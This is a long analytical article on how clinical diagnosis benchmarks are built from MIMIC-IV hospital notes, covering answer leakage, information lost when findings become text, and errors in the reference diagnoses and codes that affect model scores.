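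Six of the seven models did better with legible reports. On a scale from 1 to 5 that combines the diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and patient safety, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 2.90 to 3.28 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3.17 to 3.26. Claude Opus 4.1's score did not change. Bassett and colleagues report an average gain of about 6%.

That gain is what a report adds when a model already has the scan and the rest of the record. Bassett and colleagues published no scores for models without the scans, so it is unclear whether the models could diagnose patients without the reports because they could read the scans or because the history and blood results were enough. The specialists who set the correct diagnoses had also read the reports, which favours models that were given them.

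*ABRA* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate a radiologist's image viewer, separates reading the scan from the rest of the task. In one condition, the model receives the correct reading and only has to enter it properly, and in the other it has to read the images itself. The table gives outcome scores, from 0 to 1, for marking abnormalities and for grading breast images on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for cancer.

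| Model | Marking, reading supplied | Marking, from images | BI-RADS, reading supplied | BI-RADS, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Most of these models could do nearly everything except interpret images. Gemini 3 Pro is an exception because it also lost points when it was given the correct reading. A MIMIC-IV case is similar to the condition in which the reading is supplied, except that the model still has to name the diagnosis.

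Models also have difficulty writing a full report from a scan. *ClinFusion* (2026) scored models' CT reports out of 100 using F1, which combines how much of a model's report is right with how much of the correct report it covers. On a set of chest scans, Gemini 3 Flash scored 20.2, GPT-5.2 scored 14.1, and ClinFusion's own specialised model scored 23.9. On abdominal scans, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 23.4. In one case it described a liver as "normal in size and attenuation" when the scan showed mild fatty liver. It would probably have recognised the condition if it had read the words "decreased liver density" in a radiologist's report.

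Specialised systems perform closer to the level of radiologists. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), published by the system's maker, cites a 2025 evaluation by the hospital group Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology. Across 117 cases, evaluators found reports drafted by the earlier Harrison.Rad 1 clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, against 79.6% for radiologists' own reports. They therefore rejected about one in five of the radiologists' reports. The radiology text in MIMIC-IV is also one reader's opinion, and a model that relies on it will repeat that reader's mistakes.

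The evidence for newer general models is thinner. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) describes single runs of Claude Opus 5.5. On one CT scan, the model correctly identified lung opacity and consolidation and ruled out three other abnormalities. On another, it got five of six labels right but missed a hiatal hernia, where part of the stomach has slipped up into the chest. On a set of three knee MRI examinations, it answered all six questions about ligaments and cartilage correctly. These runs show the model reading images directly, but there are too few cases to estimate an error rate. The missed hernia may not have been an error, since the label might have come from a faulty report.

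Models from the first half of 2026 would therefore probably score much lower on a MIMIC-style test if they had to read the scans, especially when the answer depends on a small detail. Later models may have narrowed the gap, but only a test with images can measure it.

### The physical examination as a recorded judgement

Most entries in an examination note are the doctor's conclusions. The supplement to *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager and colleagues) includes a made-up patient record like those in MIMIC-CDM. It lists general appearance as "NAD", for "no acute distress". To write that, a doctor has to look at the patient's face, posture and breathing and decide that nothing is alarming. The abdomen is "soft, tender to palpation", with no guarding (muscles that tighten under the hand) and no rebound (pain when the hand lets go). Each of these findings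 depends on how hard the doctor pressed, how the patient reacted and how the doctor interpreted the reaction.

The emergency doctor found the woman's abdomen soft, but two hours later a surgeon felt tight muscles. Her appendix may have got worse in between, or the surgeon may have been better at detecting guarding. A model that reads "abdomen tender in RLQ" can't weigh those explanations, because the text omits who examined her and when.

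The vital signs are closer to raw data. The made-up record has a pulse of 44 and a blood pressure of 104/69. WizardLM, one of the tested models, concluded that the vital signs were normal apart from a slightly raised blood pressure. In fact, the blood pressure wasn't raised, and a pulse of 44 is slow for most adults. From the same note, the model correctly picked out the tenderness in the right lower abdomen, which the doctor had already interpreted. This is a single example from an old model, but it shows how much easier the doctor's words can be to use than numbers nobody has interpreted.

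Some benchmarks add another layer of interpretation. Schwethelm and colleagues extracted an examination table with nearly 4.8 million entries, each with a body system, a status of normal, abnormal or not assessed, and a list of abnormal findings. They instructed the language model to merge several observations of the same system within an examination and to turn descriptions into medical terms, so that "rapid breathing" becomes "tachypnea".

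The table has no place for a reassuring detail within an abnormal system. If the woman's note read "soft, tender in RLQ", the table would mark her abdomen "abnormal" and list the tenderness but omit the softness. A soft abdomen is one finding that might lead a doctor to wait before calling a surgeon. The table's estimated accuracy of 95.2% measures only how faithfully it copies the note, so it doesn't show whether the examiner was right.

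### Laboratory numbers

Laboratory results lose the least when they become text, because doctors also read them as numbers on a screen. MIMIC-CDM takes them from the hospital's tables, so a model doesn't depend on the few values a clinician chose to quote in the summary. The dataset has 138,788 laboratory results, about 58 per patient, and many come with a reference range, the values the laboratory considers normal.

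Clinicians and researchers still choose which results the model receives. A result exists only if a doctor ordered the test. Hager and colleagues kept only the first value of each test, to show the patient before treatment, so the model's input can't show a white-cell count rising from one morning to the next. For the full-information setting, they narrowed the list to tests that guidelines recommend for the four diseases, such as white cells, bilirubin and lipase, an enzyme from the pancreas. That list has no urine tests, so it would leave out the white cells in the woman's urine, which had pointed to a bladder infection.

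Hager and colleagues also tested whether models could interpret test values. They gave each model a test's name, value and reference range, and asked for a one-word answer of low, normal or high. This only requires comparing numbers, so a model should get every answer right. The table shows how often the models were correct when the value was abnormal.

| Model | Low values correct | High values correct |
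|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

Two of these scores are below one third, the accuracy expected from guessing at random among three words. All three models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Hager and colleagues ran them in a compressed form that fits on a single graphics card.

Removing every normal result generally improved the models' diagnoses in the full-information setting, most of all for cholecystitis. The filter shortened the text, which helped models that could take in only about 2,400 words. It also left only abnormal values, so the models did not have to compare results with reference ranges themselves.

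Filtering out normal results removes useful information, as Hager and colleagues acknowledge. A normal lipase, for example, is good evidence against pancreatitis, but after filtering, a model can't tell it from a lipase that nobody measured. Clinicians create the same gap when they quote only the striking values in a summary, and the bias from selective recording applies here too.

These numbers describe the models of 2023 and should not be used to judge current ones. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026, but indirect evidence suggests that those models would do well on it. Bassett and colleagues print one model's explanation for a patient with jaundice. The model combined the hepatitis B antigen, the type of antibody, a viral load of 2.78 million units and the pattern of liver enzymes, and correctly concluded that the infection was acute. Specialists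 gave the explanation full marks. Interpreting those results together is much harder than deciding whether one number is higher than another.

A newer problem is that models may reach a diagnosis without looking at the relevant blood tests. In the information-gathering test of Schwethelm and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite obtained at least one result from every recommended category in 78.7% of pancreatitis cases. With more reasoning, the share fell to 47.1%, while accuracy across all 19 diagnoses rose slightly. The history and imaging reports may often have been enough. If so, a high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well a model reads blood results.

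### Reading a report and producing one

Doctors act on radiologists' reports and specialists' letters much as they act on a colleague's summary, and MIMIC-IV text is a fair test of that work. Hager and colleagues' study also fairly compares how well doctors and models interpret a written case, because its four doctors read the same information as the models, laid out in a PDF.

The notes don't test whether a model can find an appendix on a scan, feel guarding or notice that a patient is lying unusually still. Doctors often use these skills alongside written reports. A surgeon who reads a report of a borderline appendix may open the scan, then press on the abdomen again. A model with only the report can't check a doubtful finding against the patient.

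The difference matters where specialists are scarce. A hospital with a CT scanner but no radiologist on duty might want a model's help more than most, but it would not have the written findings that the model relied on in the test when it had to make a diagnosis. A high score on MIMIC-CDM could therefore make a model look ready for that hospital without showing that it can work there. The hospital would need evidence from models that read the images themselves, and someone would still have to examine the patient.

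## How researchers turn the notes into test cases

A discharge summary usually states the diagnosis in several places. To make a test from it, researchers have to remove every mention of the diagnosis and still leave enough evidence for a model to reach it. They also choose the patients, the information the model starts with and the form of the answer. These choices affect how hard the test is and which kinds of patient it covers.

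### Leakage

Suppose the woman with abdominal pain had gone first to a smaller hospital, which sent her on to Boston. Parts of her summary might then look like this:

> Major Surgical or Invasive Procedure: Laparoscopic appendectomy
>
> History of Present Illness: ___ year old woman with one day of periumbilical pain migrating to the right lower quadrant. CT at outside hospital concerning for appendicitis. Transferred for surgical evaluation.
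>
> Discharge Physical Exam: Abdomen soft. Three small incisions, clean and dry.

Deleting only the discharge diagnosis would leave the answer elsewhere in the note. The history names the disease, the procedure line names the operation for it, and the incisions show that the patient has already had surgery. This is leakage, meaning that the test input reveals the answer through information that nobody had when they made the diagnosis.

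The sentence about the outside CT is a harder case. The Boston doctors had that result when the woman arrived, so including it gives a model no more information than they had, but the test then measures little besides reading. Searching for the disease's name doesn't solve the problem, because a search for "appendicitis" would miss a sentence such as "CT showed an inflamed appendix".

### What the model gets to see

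The smallest of the benchmarks, DiReCT (2024), tests reasoning more than the final answer. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, people marked the findings that support the diagnosis in 511 discharge summaries, giving researchers a chain of evidence to compare with a model's. This work is expensive, so hand-marked sets of this kind stop at a few hundred notes. Annotators can also mark only what the clinician put in the summary, so in the woman's case they could mark the migrating pain but not the loose stools.

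In the other benchmarks the model must produce the diagnosis itself, and they differ mainly in how much of the record it gets. In two of them, it predicts the codes the hospital assigned at discharge. *CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the parts of the summary that describe the patient on admission, and *CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) adds test results. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) simulates the first minutes in an emergency department.

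The remaining benchmarks use the information-gathering setting. They include MIMIC-CDM; the larger benchmark that Schwethelm and colleagues built from their MIMIC-Note-Extract tables; and the simulated conversations in *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | What the model sees | Test cases | Possible diagnoses | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliniBench | Admission sections of the summary | 69,677 | Over 1,000 shortened ICD codes | 20 diagnoses, matched to codes |
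| CliBench | Admission sections, test results from the whole stay, earlier diagnoses | 1,081 | 2,837 ICD codes occur in the set | A list of diagnoses, matched to codes |
| Gaber and colleagues | History, age, sex and race, with or without vital signs | 2,000 | Open | Three diagnoses, marked by a language model |
| MIMIC-CDM | History first, the rest on request | 2,400 | 4, which the model isn't told | One diagnosis in free text |
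| MIMIC-Note-Extract benchmark | Triage complaint, age and sex first, the rest on request | 10,000 | 19, which the model is told | One diagnosis from the list |
| MTDiag | Main complaint first, then replies to questions | 68,346 from MIMIC-IV | Open | One diagnosis, compared with an ICD code |

### "Admission notes" from the end of the stay

MIMIC-IV has no admission notes. Researchers who describe predicting a diagnosis "from admission notes" are using discharge summaries with the later sections removed. Grundmann and colleagues keep the chief complaint, the history, earlier illnesses, allergies, home medications and the examination on admission. They remove the hospital course, the pertinent results and everything about discharge.

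This removes the worst leakage, but it can't recover what a doctor wrote on the first night. The junior doctor may have pasted the woman's history from a midnight note or rewritten it after learning about the appendix, and the text doesn't show which. Both presumably happened many times in the set.

Grundmann and colleagues also keep the section headed "Major Surgical or Invasive Procedure", which they count as information available on admission. However, Schwethelm and colleagues found that of the 159,791 admissions with entries in this section, 146,515 (about 92%) listed at least one procedure from the current stay. The woman's "admission note" would therefore include "laparoscopic appendectomy" before the history. Some procedures in this section, such as a camera examination of the stomach, do come before the diagnosis, but surgeons don't remove an appendix until they suspect appendicitis.

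Ma and colleagues took more care over the sections. They wrote rules to find and remove later material, refined the rules on 1,000 sampled records, and had a specialist in clinical language processing check every record in the test set. But they then added laboratory and radiology results from the whole stay. The woman's record would therefore include the blood count from the day after surgery as well as the one from the evening she arrived. For someone who spent three weeks in hospital, most of the results could date from after the diagnosis.

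CliBench asks for all the diagnoses on the final bill, an average of 13 per visit, and some of those emerge late in the stay. Showing a model more of the stay can help it find them, but it also makes the task less like diagnosis. Grundmann and colleagues regard assigning codes from complete records as closer to extracting information than to predicting anything. Even with admission text alone, a model can copy some diagnoses, such as high blood pressure, which is usually listed under the patient's earlier illnesses.

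Ma and colleagues also measured how much each kind of input contributed. With all of them, GPT-3.5 turbo scored 20.0 out of 100 on F1 for complete codes. Its score fell by 14.6 points without the admission sections, 2.5 without the laboratory results and 1.5 without the radiology reports. Nearly three-quarters of its score therefore depended on the clinicians' account of the patient on admission. The comparison slightly understates the value of the tests, because GPT-3.5 turbo could take in only part of a long record, so removing one kind of evidence made room for more of another.

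### Trained classifiers against general models

CliniBench compares two kinds of language model. Encoder classifiers read a text and give a score to every label on a fixed list. Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, write their answer. Grundmann and colleagues trained three encoders on about 231,000 MIMIC-IV notes with their codes, and compared them with 12 generative models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Every model had to produce 20 diagnoses per patient.

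The encoders mostly outperformed the generative models by a wide margin. On notes from general hospital wards, the best encoder, GatorTronS, had the patient's main diagnosis among its 20 predictions in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.1% for the best generative model. On F1 averaged over all codes, which gives a rare disease as much weight as a common one, GatorTronS reached 26.0 after tuning, while the best generative model scored 13.1. Showing the generative models five similar patients with their codes raised their best F1 to 17.6. Asking them to reason step by step didn't reliably help. The third encoder, M2-BERT, was the exception, with an F1 of 4.5 before tuning and 11.2 after.

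The result suggests that a hospital that wants to predict its own codes from its own notes could do better with a small trained classifier than with a general model from 2024, using a tiny fraction of the computation. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because the encoders were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of how one hospital's staff write notes and how its coders code them. The generative models were given at most five examples, and a separate program had to translate their wording into codes. In one test, 5% of the largest Qwen model's descriptions exactly matched an official code title. With five examples in the prompt, the share rose to 63%.

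The generative models made some non-medical errors that an encoder can't make. They listed near-synonyms such as "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma", which became a single code, or wrote placeholders such as "diagnosis 1, diagnosis 2".

The procedure section may also have helped the encoders more than the generative models. It is near the top of the note, and two of the three encoders read only the first 512 tokens. In training, the encoders would have learned that an appendectomy goes with the code for appendicitis. A generative model could infer this without that training, so the leak might have helped both. Running the benchmark again without the procedure section would show whether it helped the encoders more.

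The 12 generative models are now old, and Grundmann and colleagues left out commercial models because of MIMIC-IV's data agreement, so the ranking shouldn't be used to judge the models of late 2026. The question of what a cut-down discharge summary can test applies equally to those models.

### Emergency cases

Gaber and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could help patients at home decide where to go and help clinicians in the emergency department. The "general user" supplies symptoms and basic personal details. The "clinical user" adds temperature, pulse, breathing rate, oxygen level and blood pressure. The model then suggests an urgency level, a medical specialty and three possible diagnoses.

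The benchmark takes vital signs from triage but symptoms from the history in the discharge summary. A woman at home might type that her stomach has been bad since yesterday and that she thinks the fish caused it, but the benchmark's "general user" would report periumbilical pain migrating to the right lower quadrant. Gaber and colleagues acknowledge that physicians' notes may bias the urgency task, because a nurse normally sets the urgency level before a doctor has assessed the patient. They would have preferred audio or video of the first contact, but none exists.

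They made several cuts to keep the cases close to arrival. They kept only histories of 50 to 2,000 characters and dropped any that mentioned "ED" or "ER", because they found that such references gave no information about the patient's symptoms. That probably removed much of the leakage too, because doctors often end a history with what the emergency department found. They checked that every stay lasted less than a day, so that few of the recorded diagnoses would be for conditions that developed later. They also excluded patients who had died. Because of these last two limits, the set underrepresents the sickest patients and those whose illness took days to diagnose.

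The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had at least one correct diagnosis among its three for 82.0% of patients, and for 82.1% when the vital signs were added. The history seems to have contained nearly everything the model could use, although a model that handled numbers better might have gained more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, and the marking was generous because it could accept an answer that fell into a broader category than the recorded diagnosis. Pairs of clinicians reviewed a sample of its verdicts. At least one of the two agreed with 95.6% of them, and both agreed with 70.7%.

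Chouayfati and colleagues start closer to the beginning of a real visit. An MTDiag conversation opens with only the main complaint, and the model has to ask about the rest. To find patients who might plausibly have consulted a chatbot instead of going to hospital, they took 425,087 emergency visits and excluded people who came by ambulance, rated their pain above 8 out of 10 or received the most urgent triage level. They kept one visit per patient. The invented woman, who came by taxi with a pain score of 7, would have met these criteria.

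Of the 68,346 patients left, 49,440 went home from the emergency department and 18,906 were admitted to the hospital. The large group who went home sets MTDiag apart, since benchmarks that depend on discharge summaries have almost no such patients. Cases in this group contain less text from clinicians and use the emergency department's diagnosis as the reference. Cases of admitted patients also include the history from the discharge summary, and some reuse material from MIMIC-CDM. Chouayfati and colleagues published the dataset without scores for any model, so it isn't yet clear how much harder these cases are.

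### Building MIMIC-CDM

Hager and colleagues looked for patients who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain caused by appendicitis, cholecystitis, pancreatitis or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Standard tests can tell these diseases apart, and MIMIC-IV contains the results.

To build MIMIC-CDM, researchers searched the hospital's diagnosis table for patients with an ICD code for appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. This is a quick way to search hundreds of thousands of stays, but it selects patients by their final diagnosis. It leaves out people who arrived with the same pain and turned out to have a kidney stone or no identifiable cause. Telling such people apart from those with appendicitis is much of an emergency doctor's work. MIMIC-CDM therefore can't test how often a model suspects a serious illness in a patient who doesn't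 have one.

When Hager and colleagues gave 80 of the cases to doctors, they mixed in 20 patients with other conditions, such as a hernia or a urinary infection, so that the doctors wouldn't notice the narrow range of diagnoses. They didn't add such patients to the 2,400 cases for the models. A model that sees one case at a time can't notice the narrow range, though one trained on the set could.

Hager and colleagues then read the discharge diagnoses by hand. They kept a patient only if one of the four diseases came first on the list, and they removed anyone who had two of the four. This excludes patients who developed pancreatitis, for example, during a long stay for something else. It also leaves only clear, single diagnoses. A gallstone can inflame the gallbladder and the pancreas at the same time, and patients with both would have been among the hardest to diagnose fully.

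Hager and colleagues then dropped every patient whose history named the disease. Most of these patients had come from another hospital that had already diagnosed them, and MIMIC-IV lacked their first test results. As they describe it, the rule would also remove someone whose doctor wrote that the pain was "similar to her diverticulitis last year" or recorded an early suspicion that proved right. The set therefore probably includes few patients with repeat attacks.

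The researchers also had to exclude patients without a recorded physical examination, laboratory tests or abdominal imaging. Guidelines for all four diseases treat the examination as essential, and a model can't be expected to diagnose from missing data. But doctors order scans for patients they think need them, so this filter favours people who looked ill enough to be scanned. It also means the model can always request an abdominal image, whereas an ordinary emergency department may have a queue for the scanner in the middle of the night. The set also excludes people who went home with antibiotics, because it depends on discharge summaries.

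Hager and colleagues kept the first result of each blood test, including results from up to a day before the official admission, because emergency department results often aren't linked to the hospital stay. They considered returning the most abnormal value, or letting a model request later ones, but thought that results from different days might conflict. They describe no such limit for imaging. In the full-information version, they ordered the abdominal reports from earliest to latest, so a scan from several days into the stay could appear beside blood results from the first evening.

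After the researchers cut the radiology reports to their findings and masked any remaining mention of the diagnosis, they had 957 patients with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis, 257 with diverticulitis and 538 with pancreatitis. A program that always answered "appendicitis" would be right in 40% of cases.

### Whether a gap can be a clue

MIMIC-IV's notes already have many underscores in place of names and dates, so a reader learns little from a gap alone but can learn more from the words around it. In "fat stranding, consistent with acute ___", a reader can tell that the missing word is a disease and that the radiologist was fairly confident of it. If the text has already described the appendix, the gap makes a diagnosis of appendicitis somewhat more certain.

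Hager and colleagues masked only the patient's own diagnosis, which leaves a less obvious clue. If a radiologist wrote "no evidence of diverticulitis" about an appendicitis patient, that phrase would stay in the record. A long record can therefore name all three of the other diseases but never the correct one. A model that knew the four candidates could pick the one that is missing. The models of 2024 weren't told the candidates, but the list has been public since the paper came out, and a newer model might have learned it in training.

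Masking can also help a model by hiding a mistake. Suppose an early ultrasound missed an inflamed gallbladder and the report read "no evidence of cholecystitis". Masking would change this to "no evidence of ___", so the model would not see the false reassurance that a doctor had to overcome.

There appears to be no published measurement of these effects on MIMIC-CDM. Researchers could easily measure them by deleting the masked sentences, or by adding gaps at random, and checking whether accuracy changed. Two results give a rough idea of what to expect. In Shahid and Iqbal's experiment with chest X-ray reports, deleting the names of the findings barely lowered a classifier's score, so the surrounding description probably matters more than the gap. In CliniBench, some generative models returned "___" as one of their diagnoses, which suggests that gaps may confuse weaker models more than they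 help them.

### The larger successor of 2026

Schwethelm and colleagues, including Hager, first used their tables to rebuild the full-information version of MIMIC-CDM. The tables separate admission examinations from discharge examinations, so the researchers could leave out findings recorded only at discharge, such as a surgical wound. Accuracy stayed the same or rose for every model they tried. The rebuild changed other things as well, but the result suggests that the earlier scores didn't depend much on leakage from discharge examinations.

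The researchers then built a new benchmark with 19 diagnoses. A clinician chose diseases that a model could identify from the available kinds of evidence. Automatic filters searched the 300,720 admissions for patients with a usable primary diagnosis and enough recorded evidence, such as an electrocardiogram for a heart attack. This left 27,963 candidates, about 9%, from which the researchers drew 10,000 cases.

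The wider range of diseases makes this set less artificial than MIMIC-CDM. It includes pneumonia, heart failure, blood clots in the lung and cellulitis (a skin infection) as well as the four abdominal diseases. The proportions are still artificial. Nine diagnoses have 730 or 731 cases each, while spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an infection of fluid in the abdomen, has 67. Blood clots in the lung are as common in this set as pneumonia, so an accurate sense of how often each illness occurs in practice doesn't improve a model's score and may lower it.

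The starting point is also closer to a real arrival, because a model begins with the patient's basic details and the complaint from triage, which for the woman would be "abd pain". It has to ask for the history, but nearly all the models did so at once and received the clinician's text from the discharge summary, word for word. Schwethelm and colleagues did screen other parts of the summary. In the section on pertinent results, which mixes findings with doctors' decisions and interpretations, they left out the fields that contained an interpretation.

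As in MIMIC-CDM, requiring sufficient evidence leaves out the thinly documented cases that doctors also have to deal with. Here the requirement applies disease by disease, so a patient who had a heart attack can't be a heart attack case if the summary doesn't mention an electrocardiogram. This is fair to the model, because the remaining records support the diagnosis in the expected way.

Schwethelm and colleagues give the model a list of all 19 diagnoses, whereas in MIMIC-CDM the model has to name the diagnosis itself. The list simplifies marking, because a program only has to look for the right name in the model's last line. It also removes some of the uncertainty from a case. The woman's CT scan showed a cyst on one ovary, and her sister had had the same problem, so the emergency doctor had to take the cyst seriously as a possible cause. The list includes no ovarian disease, so a model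 can ignore the cyst.

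## Where the correct answer comes from

Researchers score a model's answer by comparing it with a reference diagnosis. In MIMIC-IV, they can use either the diagnosis a doctor wrote in the discharge summary or the ICD codes the hospital's coders assigned to the stay. For the woman with abdominal pain, the choice hardly matters, because a surgeon removed a swollen appendix and both sources record appendicitis. For other patients, the two can differ or share a mistake, and a model's answer can then be scored incorrectly.

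### The doctor's list and the coder's list

The junior doctor on the ward writes the discharge diagnoses in her own words, perhaps just "acute appendicitis". After the patient goes home, a coder who has never met the patient reads the record and converts it into ICD codes. Under the rules described in *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), coders take diagnoses from notes by clinicians who saw the patient in person, such as admission histories, progress notes and consultations. They may not use nursing notes, and they need an operative note to code an operation.

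The coder's list is much longer than the doctor's. Schwethelm and colleagues counted an average of 12.38 codes per admission, compared with 3.30 written diagnoses. Codes also cover old illnesses, complications and details such as past smoking. A coder might add the woman's fever after the operation, which the junior doctor left out.

CliniBench, CliBench and MTDiag mark answers against codes, while Schwethelm and colleagues and Hager and colleagues use the doctor's written diagnosis. The written diagnosis is closer to what the doctor meant, but researchers usually need a program to extract it. Schwethelm and colleagues' program extracted it with an estimated accuracy of 97.1%. However, it counted every diagnosis as primary unless the doctor had labelled some as secondary, so a patient can have several "primary" diagnoses.

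### Answers that rest on later facts

Both lists reflect what hospital staff knew at the end of the stay. For codes this is deliberate, because US rules require the first code to be the condition that investigation showed was chiefly responsible for the admission. A model that sees only the first evening's evidence may therefore be graded against a diagnosis that took doctors a week to reach.

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed ten model answers from a test built on published case reports. In one case the model diagnosed a heart attack, but the reference answer was Takotsubo syndrome, a temporary weakness of the heart muscle that can look the same on arrival. In another it diagnosed inflammation of the sac around the heart, and later investigations found tuberculosis. The physicians thought these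 diagnoses fitted the patient's first presentation better than the reference answers did. Case reports tend to feature surprising diagnoses, so such mismatches are probably rarer among the common diseases in MIMIC-IV benchmarks.

A referee for *Nature* raised the same objection to MIRA, the system that questions a simulated patient. Ferber and colleagues replied that they had selected patients using both the emergency department's diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis, which excluded people admitted under a completely different first diagnosis. This makes the reference fairer, but it also removes the patients whose doctors were wrong at first, whom a better diagnostician could have helped most.

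### One author for the evidence and the answer

Incorporation bias occurs when a test's result helps to decide the diagnosis used to judge that test. A CT scan, for example, will look very accurate if doctors made the final diagnosis mostly from the scan. MIMIC-IV benchmarks have this problem because the model reads the findings that led the doctors to their diagnosis. They also have a less common form of it, because the doctor who wrote the discharge diagnosis often wrote or edited the history too, and would naturally make the two fit.

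The main effect is to make the case easier when the diagnosis is right, but when it is wrong, the text and the reference answer can contain the same error. Suppose the woman's appendix had been only slightly red and her pain had really come from a burst ovarian cyst. The surgeon removes the appendix, the pain fades over the next few days as it would have without surgery, and the junior doctor writes up a case of appendicitis, describing pain that moved to the right and leaving out the cyst. A model that reads this note and answers "appendicitis" is scored as correct.

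Some of the evidence comes from other people, which gives a partial check. The laboratory results don't depend on the junior doctor, and the radiologist's report would still mention the cyst. A pathologist's examination of the removed appendix would be better evidence than either, but the note module has no pathology reports, so a researcher would see the findings only if the summary quoted them.

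### Codes that are missing, unsupported or too coarse

Cheng and colleagues hired professional coders to review 302 stays from MIMIC-III and highlight the passage that justified each code. The new coders confirmed 2,370 of the 5,250 codes the hospital had assigned, or 45.1%, even though they could see the hospital's codes and rechecked the notes for any they had missed. They also added about 3.5 codes per stay that the hospital hadn't assigned.

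The 45.1% mostly measures how much of a bill the surviving notes can support. It doesn't mean that the hospital got more than half of its codes wrong. More than 37% of the stays had no operative notes, and procedure codes made up a third of the unconfirmed codes. Coding guidelines had also changed over the years. MIMIC-IV has the same difficulty, according to *From Documents to Spans* (2026), because the hospital's coders worked from the full chart and the public release leaves much of it out.

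Coders also disagree. When two of them independently coded the same three charts for Cheng and colleagues, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.97 after they discussed their differences. Some of the early disagreement was harmless, such as highlighting the same fact in different places.

Doctors sometimes write a diagnosis that never becomes a code. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020) describes a program that looked for diseases in the written discharge diagnoses and compared them with the assigned codes. It found signs that some common codes were undercoded by up to 35%. The program could mistake a past illness for a current one, so the true figures may be lower.

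Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalBench*, studied codes that seem to have no support in a MIMIC-IV discharge summary. They asked two language models, GPT-4o mini and o3, whether each summary supported its codes, and kept the codes that both models rejected. They added decoys, plausible codes that didn't belong to the patient. For each code, two annotators with medical training then read the summary. The final set has 352 codes that the annotators found supported and 471 that they didn't.

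Many of the codes that the models had dismissed were justified. One patient's summary didn't name kidney failure, but its drug list supported the code. The list included calcium acetate, which dialysis patients take to bind phosphate, and two other drugs common in kidney disease. The 471 unsupported codes include decoys, so the set can't show what share of MIMIC-IV's codes lack support.

Cleaning the codes automatically would be risky. GPT-5 recognised only 175 of the 352 supported codes and wrongly accepted 102 of the 471 others. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.59. Newer models may do better, but Yang and colleagues chose these cases because they were hard.

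Missing and unsupported codes probably matter most for benchmarks that ask for the whole list of codes, such as CliniBench and CliBench. The code for the main reason for a stay is likely to be the most reliable, since doctors write most about that reason. Even that code can be too coarse. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whose reference diagnosis was diverticulitis. Their model repeatedly answered epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of the small fatty tags on the outside of the bowel, and the radiology report gave the same diagnosis. The physicians who reviewed the case explained that ICD-9, the older edition of the codes, has no separate code for this condition, so the coder had used a neighbouring one. The model's more precise answer was therefore marked wrong. The difference matters to the patient, because epiploic appendagitis usually settles without antibiotics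 or surgery.

ICD-9 has about 14,000 codes, and the US version of ICD-10 has about 69,000. The newer edition should reduce the problem, but MIMIC-IV includes some hospital stays coded in ICD-9 and others in ICD-10.

### Several diseases and one reference diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues describe a second patient, whose reference diagnosis was acute cholecystitis. The model answered acute pancreatitis because the patient's lipase was very high. The full record listed pancreatitis as a secondary diagnosis, but the test accepted only one answer, so the model got no credit. MIMIC-CDM avoids this problem by excluding patients who have two of its four diseases at once. Zhang and colleagues' main test, adapted from MIRA, evidently did not exclude this patient.

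A doctor would treat both illnesses and would not call either answer simply right or wrong. When only one is marked correct, the question tests whether the model ranks two true diagnoses in the same order as the hospital did.

These two patients were among four that Zhang and colleagues chose to illustrate contrasting patterns, so they show how a reference answer can fail but not how often it does.

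### How wrong references change a score

A model's score depends on its accuracy where the reference is right and on how often it repeats the record's mistake where the reference is wrong:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × r

Here e is the share of cases with a wrong reference diagnosis, a is the model's accuracy on the other cases, and r is how often the model gives the record's wrong answer on the mislabelled ones. If 8% of reference diagnoses are wrong, a perfect diagnostician scores 92%.

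The table compares two hypothetical models on 1,000 cases, 80 of which have a wrong reference answer. One model reasons from the findings, while the other tends to give the diagnosis that the doctor's account suggests.

| | Reasons from findings | Follows the account |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the 920 cases with a right reference | 828 | 810 |
| Correct answers in the 80 cases with a wrong reference | 72 | 5 |
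| Record's wrong answer in those 80 cases | 2 | 70 |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Benchmark score | 83.0% | 88.0% |

The model that diagnoses better is 8.5 points ahead in true accuracy but 5 points behind on the benchmark. This reversal depends on r, the rate at which a model repeats errors in the labels. If coders made random slips that left no trace in the text, neither model would repeat them, and both scores would fall by about the same proportion without changing the order. The order can change when the errors are predictable from the text, as they are when the history was written to fit a mistaken diagnosis. A classifier trained on the hospital's own codes could learn to label epiploic appendagitis as diverticulitis.

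### Physicians check 181 cases

To estimate how often the reference diagnosis was wrong, Zhang and colleagues asked physicians to review 181 of the 551 cases in their main test. The first round covered 111 cases. Two board-certified physicians read the same information as the model and made their own diagnosis before seeing the record's and the model's. They then judged whether each of those two was clinically valid, and a third physician settled disagreements. The second round added 70 cases of the less common diseases, including every remaining pneumonia patient, and at least three physicians read each case.

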